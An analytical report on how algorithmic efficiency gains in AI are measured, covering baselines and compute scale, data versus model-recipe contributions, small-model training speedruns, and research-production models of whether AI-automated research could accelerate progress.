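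The measured rate changes again if the baseline is a Transformer that follows Kaplan's rule for dividing compute. The advantage of an optimal split over that rule shrinks until budgets reach about 6 × 10^18 FLOP, then grows. Against this baseline, the series would seem to get less efficient each year while its models were small. At much larger budgets, with compute growing 3.5-fold a year, the paper's formula implies that the gain would roughly double every year, faster than against the LSTM.

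The 0% rate depends on the assumption that mixture of experts gives a constant gain. In Ant Group's experiments, the gain grew by about 26% with each tenfold increase in compute, which would make the rate against a dense Transformer about 13% a year. A commenter on *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the LessWrong post that announced the paper, disputes the size of the gain. The commenter puts it at threefold for models that use one expert in eight and sixfold for models that use one in 32, if each kind of model trains on the amount of text that suits it. A different constant gain would still leave the rate at 0% a year.

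### The same years at different budgets

The measured rate depends as much on the compute budget as on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the total gain since the LSTM at about 20-fold for models trained with 10^16 FLOP and 3,360-fold at the 2023 frontier of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Over 2012 to 2023, these gains average factors of 1.3 and 2.1 a year, or halving times of about 30 and 11 months. Moore's law would have made hardware about 32 times more efficient in ten years. Someone training tiny models may therefore have gained less from better algorithms than from better chips, while a frontier developer gained far more from algorithms.

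The smaller total is also more reliable because it doesn't require a long extrapolation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that the way efficiency gains depend on scale might itself change at larger scales. Slopes measured on small models would then be a poor guide to large ones.

Forethought makes a similar comparison for 2017 to 2025. If compute grows as it did historically, the efficiency gain is 21,400-fold, with a halving time of about 7 months. If compute is fixed at 10^18 FLOP, the gain is 155-fold, with a halving time of about 13 months. Both totals use figures from the first version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues, who have since cut their total for 2023 by about half, so the halving time with growing compute is probably longer than 7 months. Forethought points out that a different fixed budget would give a different halving time.

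### Three quantities with one name

"Algorithmic progress" can refer to the gain from new ideas at a fixed budget, the gain from applying existing ideas with a larger budget, or the two combined. At any moment they are related by

growth in measured gain = growth from new ideas + s × growth in compute,

where the growth rates are logarithmic and s is the power with which the gain rises with compute. For the imaginary series measured against an LSTM, new ideas contribute nothing, s is 0.39 and compute grows at ln 3.5, or 1.25, a year. The sum is 0.49, and e^0.49 is 1.63.

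Forethought's 21,400-fold gain is the product of a 155-fold gain from new ideas at 10^18 FLOP and a 138-fold gain from using those ideas at larger budgets, so each accounts for about half of the doublings. The share credited to new ideas depends on the fixed budget at which they are measured, and is larger when that budget is larger. If a developer had already had the 2025 budget in 2017, moving from an LSTM to the best method of 2025 would have given it the whole 21,400-fold gain without any growth in compute.

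Different kinds of study measure different parts of this:

| Kind of study | How it makes the comparison | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ablations on small models | Same performance, at low compute | New ideas at small scale |
| Scaling experiments | Old and new methods trained at many budgets | All three, as far as the curves can be trusted |
| Fits to published perplexities | One assumed slope for old and new methods | New ideas and larger budgets combined |
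| Least compute that reaches a given score | Same performance, later models | New ideas, better data and help from larger models |
| Combined capability scores | Slope taken from one recent family of models | New ideas and better data relative to that family |

According to Epoch AI's newsletter, the statistical models tend to assume that efficiency gains don't depend on scale, while the trend lines through record-setting models have too little data to show whether they do. In a fit that gives LSTMs and Transformers the same slope, the Transformer's growing advantage can look like progress over time, because later models are also larger. A trend line at a fixed score avoids this error. In the imaginary series, matching the first model five years later would take as much compute as before, so the trend line would be flat.

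Actual trend lines since 2023 are steep, so growing budgets can't fully explain recent progress. Epoch AI also observed that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. It thinks improved data is probably a better explanation for this than scale-dependent innovations.

### Who benefits, and how soon others catch up

Suppose a small developer trains models with 10^18 FLOP and a large one with 10^22, and both switch from LSTMs to Transformers. On the fitted curves, the large developer gains about 36 times more from the switch, so its lead in effective compute grows from 10,000-fold to about 360,000-fold. If the gain were the same at every scale, the lead would stay at 10,000-fold. Small developers may also be slow to recognise methods that help more at larger scales, because their tests are too small to show the benefit.

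Even efficiency gains that are the same at every scale help leading developers as well as followers. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, by Pilz, Heim and Brown, distinguishes an access effect, where more developers can afford a given level of performance, from a performance effect, where each developer gets more performance from its budget. Heim and Pilz conclude in a summary of that work, *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, that falling costs also help the largest investors keep their lead. Gains that grow with scale strengthen the performance effect for those investors.

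The relevant baseline for predicting when a capability will require little compute is the method that first achieved it. If a model needed 10^25 FLOP to train, a halving time of eight months implies that matching it three years later would take about 4 × 10^23 FLOP. But if that halving time came entirely from using Transformers at larger budgets, matching the model would still take 10^25 FLOP, because it was already a Transformer.

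Forethought applies this argument to a proposed international agreement that would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP. Under the proposal's assumption that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP would come under the cap after about four years. If much of the historical rate came from growing compute budgets, the cap would work for longer.

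A new method with a steeper slope would have the opposite effect, reducing compute requirements by a larger factor for capabilities that take a lot of compute than for modest ones. On the fitted curves, current methods could match an LSTM trained with 10^16 FLOP using about 15 times less compute, and one trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP using roughly 600 times less. A scale-dependent innovation can therefore greatly reduce the compute followers need to match a leader's result, if the leader reached it without that innovation.

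Data on recent models show very fast catch-up. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, to its training compute, release period and developer. Efficiency gains shared by all developers totalled a factor of 7.5 between the first and last periods. But the least compute any major developer used to reach a score of 15% (corrected for guessing) fell 50-fold, from about 1.3 × 10^23 to 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP. When small developers are included, it fell by a factor of about 8,000.

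The larger factors are a poor measure of what a typical small developer could do, because they compare the first model to reach a score with the most efficient later one, and efficiency varied widely between models. Even after allowing for developer and release period, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times more efficient than those at the 10th. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft used compute about 60 times more efficiently than small developers did, while DeepSeek used it only 2.3 times more efficiently. They say possible reasons for such differences include high-quality data and larger "teacher" models.

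For the best models, however, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance to compute, and calculate that growth in compute alone could account for the entire improvement in the top score. Gundlach and colleagues give algorithms a large role, but they use a different baseline. Mertens and colleagues compare recent models with one another, so they credit compute with gains that a comparison with LSTMs would credit partly to the Transformer. The exact share is uncertain because their top model is GPT-4.5, whose training compute OpenAI has not disclosed. They also use one slope for all developers, so their results can't show whether small developers get less from each innovation.

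A widening gap in effective compute also doesn't have to widen the gap in performance. MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy (MIT IDE, 2026) argues that models trained with modest resources will approach the best ones because extra compute helps less and less. The Modern Transformer curve shows how this could happen. A developer with 10^22 FLOP has a loss about 0.41 lower than one with 10^20. If both use a hundred times as much compute, the difference shrinks to about 0.27. It is less clear whether the two models would then be about equally useful, since a small difference in loss can matter a lot for a difficult task.

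The evidence for unequal benefits is therefore strongest for the move from LSTMs to Transformers. Nearly every developer has now made that move, so it no longer reduces the compute needed to reproduce today's capabilities. Recent reductions in the compute needed to reach a fixed score must have other causes, and small developers have clearly benefited from them, though perhaps with help from larger models.

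### What a rate has to specify

Readers can interpret a rate only if they know the reference algorithm, the compute level, the performance measure and the period. The name of an architecture isn't enough to identify the reference algorithm, because a dense Transformer trained on the wrong amount of text is a weaker baseline than a well-trained one. The comment about mixture of experts shows that the difference can be several-fold.

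A stated compute level has to specify whether it refers to the older method's compute or the newer one's. The measured gain also depends on the performance measure, even within one dataset. When Mertens and colleagues replaced MMLU-Pro with a set of difficult mathematics problems, the shared efficiency gain over the same period rose from 7.5-fold to 11-fold.

The start date can matter more than any of these if it falls near a large innovation. The Transformer, published in 2017, accounts for nearly all of Forethought's 155-fold gain at 10^18 FLOP. The later figures from Gundlach and colleagues imply that everything since has added less than a factor of 3 at that budget, so a period starting in 2018 would have a halving time of more than four years instead of 13 months. This estimate excludes improvements in data.

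Their main result is that a mixture-of-experts Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in 2023 needed about 3,360 times less compute than a one-layer LSTM to reach the same loss on web text. The compute needed therefore fell by a factor of 2.1 a year if the LSTM represents the methods of 2012, or 2.5 a year if it represents those of 2014. The eight-month halving time can't be tied to a particular compute level in this way, because the formula behind it assumes that the compute level makes no difference.

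## Retraining old and new recipes to separate data from model design

The experiments that compared LSTMs with Transformers trained every model on the same text, so they could not show how much of the efficiency gain came from better text. Some researchers think most of it did. Training old and new model designs on both old and new datasets would test this directly.

### The argument that most progress is in the data

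In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) argues that forecasters should split AI progress into compute, algorithms and data. He thinks model designs and training methods changed little from 2022 to 2024, while developers trained larger models on more and better data. He accepts that some newer methods, such as the Muon optimizer, helped, but thinks better data helped far more.

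His main example compares Alibaba's Qwen3 with Meta's older Llama 2. He describes their architectures and training set-ups as practically identical, yet Qwen3 performs far better. Llama 2's training data was mostly lightly filtered web pages that happened to include some mathematics and code. Qwen3's also included large amounts of synthetic data (text generated by other models), much of it mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions like those in benchmarks.

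Millidge also points to spending on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell training data, each had revenue of about $1 billion, most of it, he believes, from AI companies. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including simulated environments where models practise tasks. This spending shows that developers expect data to help, but not how much compute it saves.

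According to Millidge, the benefit of data goes unnoticed because nobody has released a model of GPT-4's size trained on data of GPT-3's quality. He expects such a model would do much worse than GPT-4 on every benchmark. Without that comparison, analysts credit the improvement to scale or algorithms.

He compares recent gains to the Flynn effect, the long rise in average IQ scores. Data that resembles a test can raise scores more than it raises general ability. Llama 2 would probably still answer questions about obscure forum posts from 2008 better than Qwen3, but no benchmark measures that.

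The size of any gain from data therefore depends on how a study measures performance. Byrnes points out that better training data only slightly improves perplexity on a fixed text. Better data can't explain much of the eight-month halving time, which comes from perplexities, but it could explain more of the faster rates from benchmark scores.

One of Byrnes's readers gave an example that shows how hard it is to separate the two explanations after the fact. Gopher, from 2021, matched two families of open models from 2023 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, with about a tenth of the compute. The reader presented this as an efficiency gain that didn't depend on distillation or synthetic data. Byrnes replied that Gopher's developer, DeepMind, had about 20 times more book text than the open models' dataset. Better-tuned training could also explain the gap, and he doesn't consider the example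 strong evidence for either side.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Another reader argued that synthetic data should count as algorithmic progress, because better algorithms produce it. The person who shared Millidge's essay on the forum LessWrong also made a mistaken argument, citing work by Gundlach and colleagues as support. A co-author replied that the work doesn't claim data fills the gap between its total and the earlier 22,000-fold estimate, and that it measures loss, not capabilities.

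Millidge proposed training a 2022 model design and a 2025 model design on data from each year, using the same compute for every run. He said he would bet heavily that the data matters more than the design.

### The compute that distillation leaves out

Distillation can make gains from data look larger than they are, because analysts usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model. Epoch AI notes that synthetic data often causes the same problem.

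DistilBERT's efficiency gain depends on how much of the compute used to train its teacher, BERT, is counted. Training DistilBERT itself took 3% of BERT's training compute, a 33-fold gain. If all of BERT's training is counted too, the total rises to 103%, and there is no gain. If a hundred such models shared BERT as their teacher, each would account for 1% of BERT's training compute plus 3% for its own training. The total of 4% would be a 25-fold gain.

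The appropriate figure depends on the developer. A company that can use an existing large model's outputs avoids most of the compute, but one building the most capable model yet can't do this. It may later use its largest model to train a cheaper one, however, and Epoch AI thinks there is some chance that OpenAI partly distilled its o3 model from GPT-4.5.

Distillation could also produce an apparently steady trend. One of Byrnes's readers objected that it should raise efficiency only once, when developers first adopt it. Byrnes answered that the teachers keep improving. For example, one developer might distil an older version of Claude into a model with 100 billion parameters, and another might distil a newer version into a model with 40 billion and get the same scores. The small models would need less and less compute to reach those scores as long as somebody trained better teachers, and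 a study that counted only the small models would miss the growing amount of compute used to train the teachers.

Distilled models and synthetic data can't explain every fast estimate. Epoch AI points out that some studies tried to exclude them and still found very rapid progress.

### Seven model recipes and seven datasets

In September 2026, Patel and Han published an experiment much like the one Millidge had proposed. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public model recipe and one public dataset. A recipe includes the architecture, the optimizer, the starting values of the parameters and the learning-rate schedule. The recipes begin with GPT-2 and end with OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2.

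The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, is far larger, draws on much broader collections of web pages, and uses more sophisticated filtering. A typical modern method is to train a separate model to predict which pages will improve a language model's performance and to keep only those.

Patel and Han trained models at five compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. At each budget they tried several ways of dividing compute between parameters and tokens, and chose the split with the lowest loss on unseen text from the same dataset. Every model used GPT-2's tokenizer and a context length of 2,048 tokens.

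The researchers couldn't use loss to compare models trained on different datasets, so they used OLMES, a combination of ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple-choice. To calculate a gain, they took the score of an older recipe or dataset at a given budget and found the smallest budget at which the newer one matched that score. They repeated the runs used for these calculations at least three times with different random starting points.

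| What changed between 2019 and 2025 | Total gain | Average factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 12.0 | 1.51 (1.45–1.57) |
| Model recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 (1.19–1.29) |
| Both together | About 15 | 1.57 (1.49–1.65) |

The separate totals are for a budget of 10^19 FLOP, and the combined total comes from compounding the yearly factor over six years. The ranges extend one standard deviation on either side.

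Patel and Han divide 12.0 by 3.7 and conclude that data contributed 3.24 times more than models. Because efficiency gains multiply, logarithms give a better idea of the shares:

ln 12.0 / (ln 12.0 + ln 3.7) ≈ 0.66.

By this measure, data accounts for about two-thirds of the gain. The 3.7-fold gain from newer recipes is also roughly consistent with the ablation results, in which small models gained only modestly after the Transformer.

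The combined gain is harder to understand because it is smaller than the separate gains imply. Patel and Han report that the gains from data and models are mostly independent. If so, they should multiply to a factor of about 44, or 1.88 a year. The measured factor of 1.57 a year compounds to only 15 over the same period, and even the top of its range gives only 20.

Their evidence that recipes and datasets affect scores independently comes from training each of the 49 combinations once, at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP. They predicted each combination's score by adding a fixed number of points for its recipe to a fixed number for its dataset. This explained 88% of the variation in scores, leaving 12% for noise and interactions between recipes and datasets.

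Gains that add up in points may not multiply in compute, because an extra point is worth the same multiple of compute everywhere only if scores rise equally fast at every budget. A model with both improvements needs only about 7 × 10^17 FLOP to match the score the 2019 model reaches at 10^19. If newer recipes help less at such small budgets, the combined gain will be less than 44. This is a possible explanation, but Patel and Han did not test it.

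The discrepancy makes data's share less certain. If both separate gains are relative to the 2019 combination, a developer who already had the new data would gain only 1.25-fold from the new recipe, while one who already had the new recipe would gain about fourfold from the new data. Data then accounts for 92% of the logarithm of the combined gain if the data changes first, and 52%, still slightly more than the recipe, if the recipe changes first.

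### What the small models may miss

A factor of 1.57 a year corresponds to a halving time of about 18 months, much longer than the eight months estimated from published perplexities. Patel and Han think their models were too small to benefit from many improvements, including some of OLMo-2's normalization methods. Because they used short passages, they also couldn't detect any benefit for long texts. Some recent changes mainly make a model cheaper to run, which doesn't count as a saving in training. They also used one tokenizer throughout, so their estimate excludes any progress in tokenizers.

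The choice of tests also affected the result. The Pile, a newer dataset than OpenWebText, did much worse. It combines 22 sources, including medical papers, patents, legal opinions and code, and Patel and Han suggest that this material helps little with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. A programming test might have ranked the datasets differently. Some of the 12-fold gain may therefore come from newer datasets being better suited to OLMES, which is similar to Millidge's point about the Flynn effect.

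The estimate for model recipes has problems too. At 10^19 FLOP, the GPT-NeoX recipe did worse than GPT-2's, although it had done better at smaller budgets and reached a lower loss on one of the newer datasets. Patel and Han tuned the peak learning rate carefully but couldn't search every training setting. They expect the true uncertainty in this estimate to be larger than their ranges indicate.

They think data quality might matter less at larger scales. A small model has little capacity to spare for poor text, but a large one may be able to learn from almost anything useful. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so developers have to train on it repeatedly, which is a bigger problem for leading models because they train on so many tokens.

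Model design might matter more at those scales, in a way that a compute-equivalent gain doesn't capture. Patel and Han argue that model design has mainly contributed by making large training runs possible. As models and clusters of chips grow, training can become unstable, run out of memory or become impractically slow. A design change that prevents these problems may do nothing for a small model that would have trained successfully anyway.

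However, they also left out some of the data that Millidge considers most important. Most of their datasets are selections from the same collection of web pages. They didn't test text written by paid experts or new ways of generating synthetic data. Including these could increase data's share.

### Competitions to reach GPT-2's level

Public competitions to train small models quickly also measure progress at a fixed level of performance. In the NanoGPT speedrun, which started in May 2024, contributors try to train a model like the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to a loss of 3.28 on web text in the shortest time. Everyone uses eight Nvidia H100 chips and the same dataset, so faster times can't come from better hardware or data.

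METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Expenditure horizon* (2026) that the record fell from about 45 minutes to less than 2 by April 2026. That 33-fold gain is about nine times the gain Patel and Han found for model recipes, and it took a third of the time.

Some of the speedup came from catching up with known techniques. METR found that the early records mostly used or adapted these, while the later ones were increasingly original. Training time fell by 57%, or 2.3-fold, in the roughly 15 months from January 2025, when original ideas became more common, so the earlier records must have contributed about 14-fold. Faster software doesn't seem to explain much of the total. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026) found that nearly all the gains came from reducing the number of operations.

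The speedrun's contributors were also optimizing one small model for one target, whereas Patel and Han used published recipes that mostly weren't designed for such small budgets. Some of the speedrun's improvements may not help other models, but METR notes that Muon, which began as an optimizer for NanoGPT, is now widely used.

The speedrun weakens the claim that small-scale training has little room to become more efficient. Gundlach and colleagues found only a 20-fold gain at 10^16 FLOP over eleven years, and much of that came from the Transformer. The speedrun's contributors gained more than that in two years, starting from a model that was already a Transformer. Progress at small scale may have been slow partly because researchers put little effort into small models. The ablations also didn't test several methods that helped in the speedrun, including Muon.

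Andrej Karpathy's nanochat project holds a similar competition in which contributors can also change the data. According to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, the aim is to train a model that beats the largest GPT-2's score on CORE, a combination of 22 tests, as quickly as possible on eight H100s. The record was 3.04 hours in late January 2026. A week later, lower-precision arithmetic and larger batches had helped cut it by 9%, to 2.76 hours. In March, a contributor switched to ClimbMix, a dataset from Nvidia, and that change alone cut the time by another 27%, to 2.02 hours. This is only one example, but it is consistent with Patel and Han's results.

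### Where the 700-fold figure comes from

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham and colleagues, gives a much larger figure for progress at GPT-2's level. It states in a footnote, without citing a source, that algorithmic progress reduced the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Cunningham was also the lead author of METR's article on the speedrun, which had given the same figure two months earlier and attributed it only to "some measures", without naming them.

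The speedrun alone can't account for it. After its 33-fold gain, another 21-fold would have to come from the years before it began.

The closest documented comparison is Karpathy's calculation for nanochat, which Willison (2026) quotes. OpenAI trained GPT-2 for 168 hours on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips, which cost about $43,000 at $8 per chip per hour. Nanochat's 3.04-hour run on eight H100s cost about $73, roughly 600 times less. At the same hourly price, the reduction would have passed 700-fold between the February and March records, when the training time fell below about 2.6 hours.

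If the 700-fold figure comes from this comparison, the footnote describes it incorrectly, because the comparison measures cost at a given benchmark score, not training time at a given loss. Training time had fallen only 55-fold by January. By mid-March it had fallen about 100-fold, based on a record of 1.65 hours reported by RepoPilot, a site that summarises software projects.

The cost comparison also reflects better hardware, as Karpathy (2026) acknowledges in *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*. Byrnes estimates a sixfold gain from hardware by assuming that computation per dollar grew by 30% a year for seven years. Chip specifications allow a rough check. An H100 can do about 990 trillion operations a second, and a TPU v3 chip about 123 trillion. If each run used a similar share of its chips' maximum speed, 32 TPU chips running for 168 hours would have done about 27 times as many operations as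 the nanochat run.

There is a complication, because Google's list price of $8 an hour was for a board with four TPU v3 chips. Two readings are possible:

| | If OpenAI used 32 boards | If OpenAI used 32 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of training GPT-2 | About $43,000 | About $11,000 |
| Total reduction in cost | About 590-fold | About 150-fold |
| Part due to cheaper computation | About 5-fold | About 5-fold |
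| Part due to fewer operations | About 110-fold | About 27-fold |
| Yearly factor without hardware | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Under both readings, a dollar bought about five times more computation in 2026, close to Byrnes's estimate. Hardware therefore explains between a quarter and a third of the doublings in the cost reduction. The rest includes better data as well as better algorithms, so if the footnote's 700-fold figure came from this comparison, there is little support for attributing it to algorithms alone.

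According to a copy of nanochat's documentation on the site Mintlify, training a model of GPT-2's ability takes about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. This is close to Patel and Han's largest compute budget, and the lower yearly factor of 1.6 almost matches their combined factor of 1.57. The higher factor of 2.0 would fit better with the speedrun's 33-fold gain, none of which came from data. At either rate, progress at this scale was slower than the eight-month halving time implies, but it still produced a large reduction in compute over seven years.

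### Progress when training compute barely grows

All these experiments used small models, and most of them covered only pre-training. For the most capable models, Anson Ho makes an indirect argument in a newsletter for Epoch AI. Ho argues that capabilities improved in the year to February 2026 with little growth in training compute. Gains from applying existing methods with more compute should disappear when compute stops growing, so Ho favours better data as the explanation.

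The observation is stronger evidence against scale than for data, because new training methods could have produced the same improvement. Patel and Han say that much of the progress of the last two years came from reinforcement learning, which their experiment didn't include. Reinforcement learning needs both a training method and suitable tasks for the model to practise on, so there may be no single correct way to divide the credit between algorithms and data.

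Total compute may also have grown more than published figures show, because they mostly leave out post-training and the extra compute that reasoning models use to answer questions. Ho also allows that better data could make performance rise more steeply with compute, in which case data and scale would both be part of the explanation.

Better data doesn't clearly explain the fastest estimates either. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At Ho's preferred rate of 10-fold a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods and data would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's. Ho finds that hard to believe because the two designs are so similar. Patel and Han's combined gain is only 15-fold. Even if the gains from data and models multiplied fully, to 44-fold, post-training, distillation and gains that grow with scale would have to supply the remaining factor of more than 20,000. The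 10-fold rate may also be too high for the earlier years, since Ho thinks progress could have sped up with the recent growth of post-training.

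## What models of research say about future returns

Efficiency gains have so far required a growing amount of research. For example, staff numbers at OpenAI and Anthropic grew two- to threefold a year from 2022 to 2024, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The past rate of progress therefore doesn't show what would happen if research effort stopped growing, or if it suddenly grew much faster because AI systems did the work. Economists study such questions with a production function for research, a formula that relates progress to research effort.

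### How effort produces efficiency

The economist Charles Jones proposed the standard formula in 1995 to explain productivity growth in whole economies. For algorithms, it is

dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β),

where A is algorithmic efficiency, L is research effort and dA/dt is the rate at which efficiency rises. The exponent λ describes how well researchers can work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only 41% faster, because some of them duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how much harder improvements become to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency,

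g_A = L^λ × A^(−β).

When β is positive, the same effort produces slower percentage growth as efficiency rises. Steady growth requires L^λ to rise as fast as A^β, so λ × g_L = β × g_A, where g_L is the growth rate of effort. Rearranging gives the returns to research:

r = λ/β = g_A/g_L.

If effort grows steadily, efficiency doubles r times for each doubling of cumulative effort. If effort stays constant, progress continues but slows, because each doubling of cumulative effort takes longer than the last. After ten years of work, the next doubling takes another ten years, and the one after that takes twenty.

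### The threshold when AI systems do the research

Suppose AI systems replaced all human researchers, and the number of chips stayed fixed. More efficient software would let more of these systems run on the same chips, so L would grow in proportion to A. Putting A in place of L gives

g_A = A^(λ−β).

If λ is greater than β, r is above 1 and each improvement makes the next one arrive sooner. Growth is steady if r is 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

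Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a simple example. One AI researcher writes a paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, which lets a second AI run on the same chips. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months to write them. The doubling after that takes 18 papers, which four AIs write in four and a half months. Progress slows because the work triples each time while the workforce only doubles. This corresponds to an r of 0.63.

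If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, r is 1.7 and successive doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months. The formula therefore gives infinite efficiency after eight months. But r would fall as software approached physical limits, and nobody knows how far away those are.

Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last, but twice as many researchers share it, so the time it takes changes by a factor of 2^(1/r − 1). If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but efficiency still rises 32-fold in about ten months. If r is 3 instead, the fifth doubling takes less than five days. Progress can therefore be rapid for a while even when r is below 1, but it can't keep accelerating.

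In the example, efficiency means running more copies of an AI on the same chips, but most measurements are of training efficiency. More efficient training doesn't by itself allow more copies to run, though a developer can use it to train a more capable AI researcher.

### Published estimates of r

The easiest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compares this shortcut with methods that fit Jones's formula to data and allow for random variation.

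Their best software data came from the chess program Stockfish. They measured efficiency by how much less computation later versions needed for the same playing strength, and research effort by the number of tests that contributors ran each day. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so the shortcut gives an r of 2.4, but the fitted value was only 0.83. With the fitted value, 23% growth in testing would sustain efficiency growth of about 19% a year, far below the actual 55%. The shortcut wrongly put r above 1 because it assumes that growth has already settled at a steady rate.

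| Field | Fitted r | Range | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning, experience needed | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 1.66 |
| Solving logical constraints (SAT) | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | 1.51 |
| Stockfish | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 | 2.4 |
| US economy, total factor productivity | 0.25 | standard error 0.06 | 0.27 |

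The ranges in the first four rows are 90% intervals. For each of these fields, Erdil and colleagues combined a single long-run figure for efficiency growth with broad starting assumptions about λ and β, and measured effort by the number of authors publishing on the subject. So the close match with the shortcut in computer vision is not independent confirmation. Even the Stockfish estimate, which rests on 255 measurements, isn't statistically distinguishable from 1.

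The estimate of r depends as much on what counts as effort as on the method. In a new field, the number of people on leading projects may grow much faster than the number of researchers in the wider field, and a faster-growing measure of effort gives a lower r. Progress can also increase effort, because people join fields that look promising.

The data for the US economy have another problem. Productivity and the number of researchers both rose so steadily that 66 years of data are about as useful for separating λ from β as three independent observations would be. Erdil and colleagues couldn't rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity, and the estimate of 0.25 requires assuming that it had some effect.

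None of these estimates is for language models. Forethought started from the computer vision figure and raised it to a guess of 1 to 4. Post-training and faster ways of running models add to the gains from better training, perhaps doubling r, and new capabilities that efficiency figures miss might double it again. Forethought then lowered the guess to 0.5 to 2 for a world where the amount of hardware is fixed, since past progress may have depended on growing compute. Both adjustments are judgements, and the final range leaves open whether progress would accelerate.

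### How r depends on the past rate

With the shortcut, uncertainty about past efficiency carries straight over to r. Growth rates are logarithms of yearly factors, so if efficiency grew tenfold a year instead of threefold and effort grew at the same rate in both cases, r would be higher by a factor of

ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1.

| Efficiency gain per year | r if effort doubles each year | r if effort triples each year |
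|---|---|---|
| 1.57 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| 50 | 5.6 | 3.6 |

The gain of 1.57 comes from Patel and Han's retraining of small models, and the other gains are within the range of estimates for large models. If a rate includes gains from better data, the effort it is compared with should include the people and money used to produce that data.

### A feedback loop with current numbers

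AI systems already do some of the research, so Cunningham and colleagues modelled a gradual version of this feedback. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more effort produces better algorithms. They call the result a self-sustaining acceleration if progress keeps speeding up without more human researchers or compute. This happens when

r × (effect of capability on effort) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1,

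where each effect is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in the other.

They put r at 1. For efficiency, they used Ho and colleagues' threefold yearly gain, and for effort, they assumed that staff numbers and experimental compute were each growing about threefold a year. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which past models scored about 4.5 points higher for each doubling of training compute. They assumed that doubling efficiency has the same effect.

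With r at 1, the next doubling of efficiency takes as long as the last one only if research effort also doubles. To keep that pace, the 4.5 points gained from the first doubling would have to double research effort, which means about 17% more effort for each point, compounded (0.15 in natural logarithms). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have to make Anthropic's research about 17% more productive.

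Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of the actual effect. Anthropic staff reported in a survey that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, made them about four times as productive. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than that model, and

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09,

or about 9% a point. This would make the loop a little over half as strong as it needs to be.

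They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also comes from a survey about Mythos Preview, whereas the 16-point lead belongs to a different model. More importantly, it describes the productivity of staff, who are only one input to research. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour has the same weight in producing research, making it four times as productive multiplies total research effort by only 4^(1/3), or about 1.6, which works out to about 3% per point.

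An average over 16 points can also hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each of those points would have had an effect of 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing, and they say their model doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The result also depends on the past rate of efficiency gains. At tenfold a year, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 8% a point, just below the 9% estimate. But using a higher rate sometimes means changing another input to the formula too. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, for example, estimates a higher rate if extra compute adds less capability, and extra efficiency must then add less too. The higher r and the smaller effect cancel out, so the threshold stays the same.

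The threshold falls only if better methods add more capability each year than the calculation assumes. At the assumed slope, a threefold efficiency gain adds about 7 index points a year, and a tenfold gain adds about 15. Data on capability at constant compute are therefore more useful here than another estimate of the efficiency rate alone.

### How much AI speeds up research in laboratories

Evidence from inside AI companies is recent but hard to convert into a measure of research effort. In a METR survey published in May 2026, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Over the same 16 index points, that would be a gain of only 2–4% per point, even before allowing for other inputs. Anthropic reports that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more useful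 discoveries.

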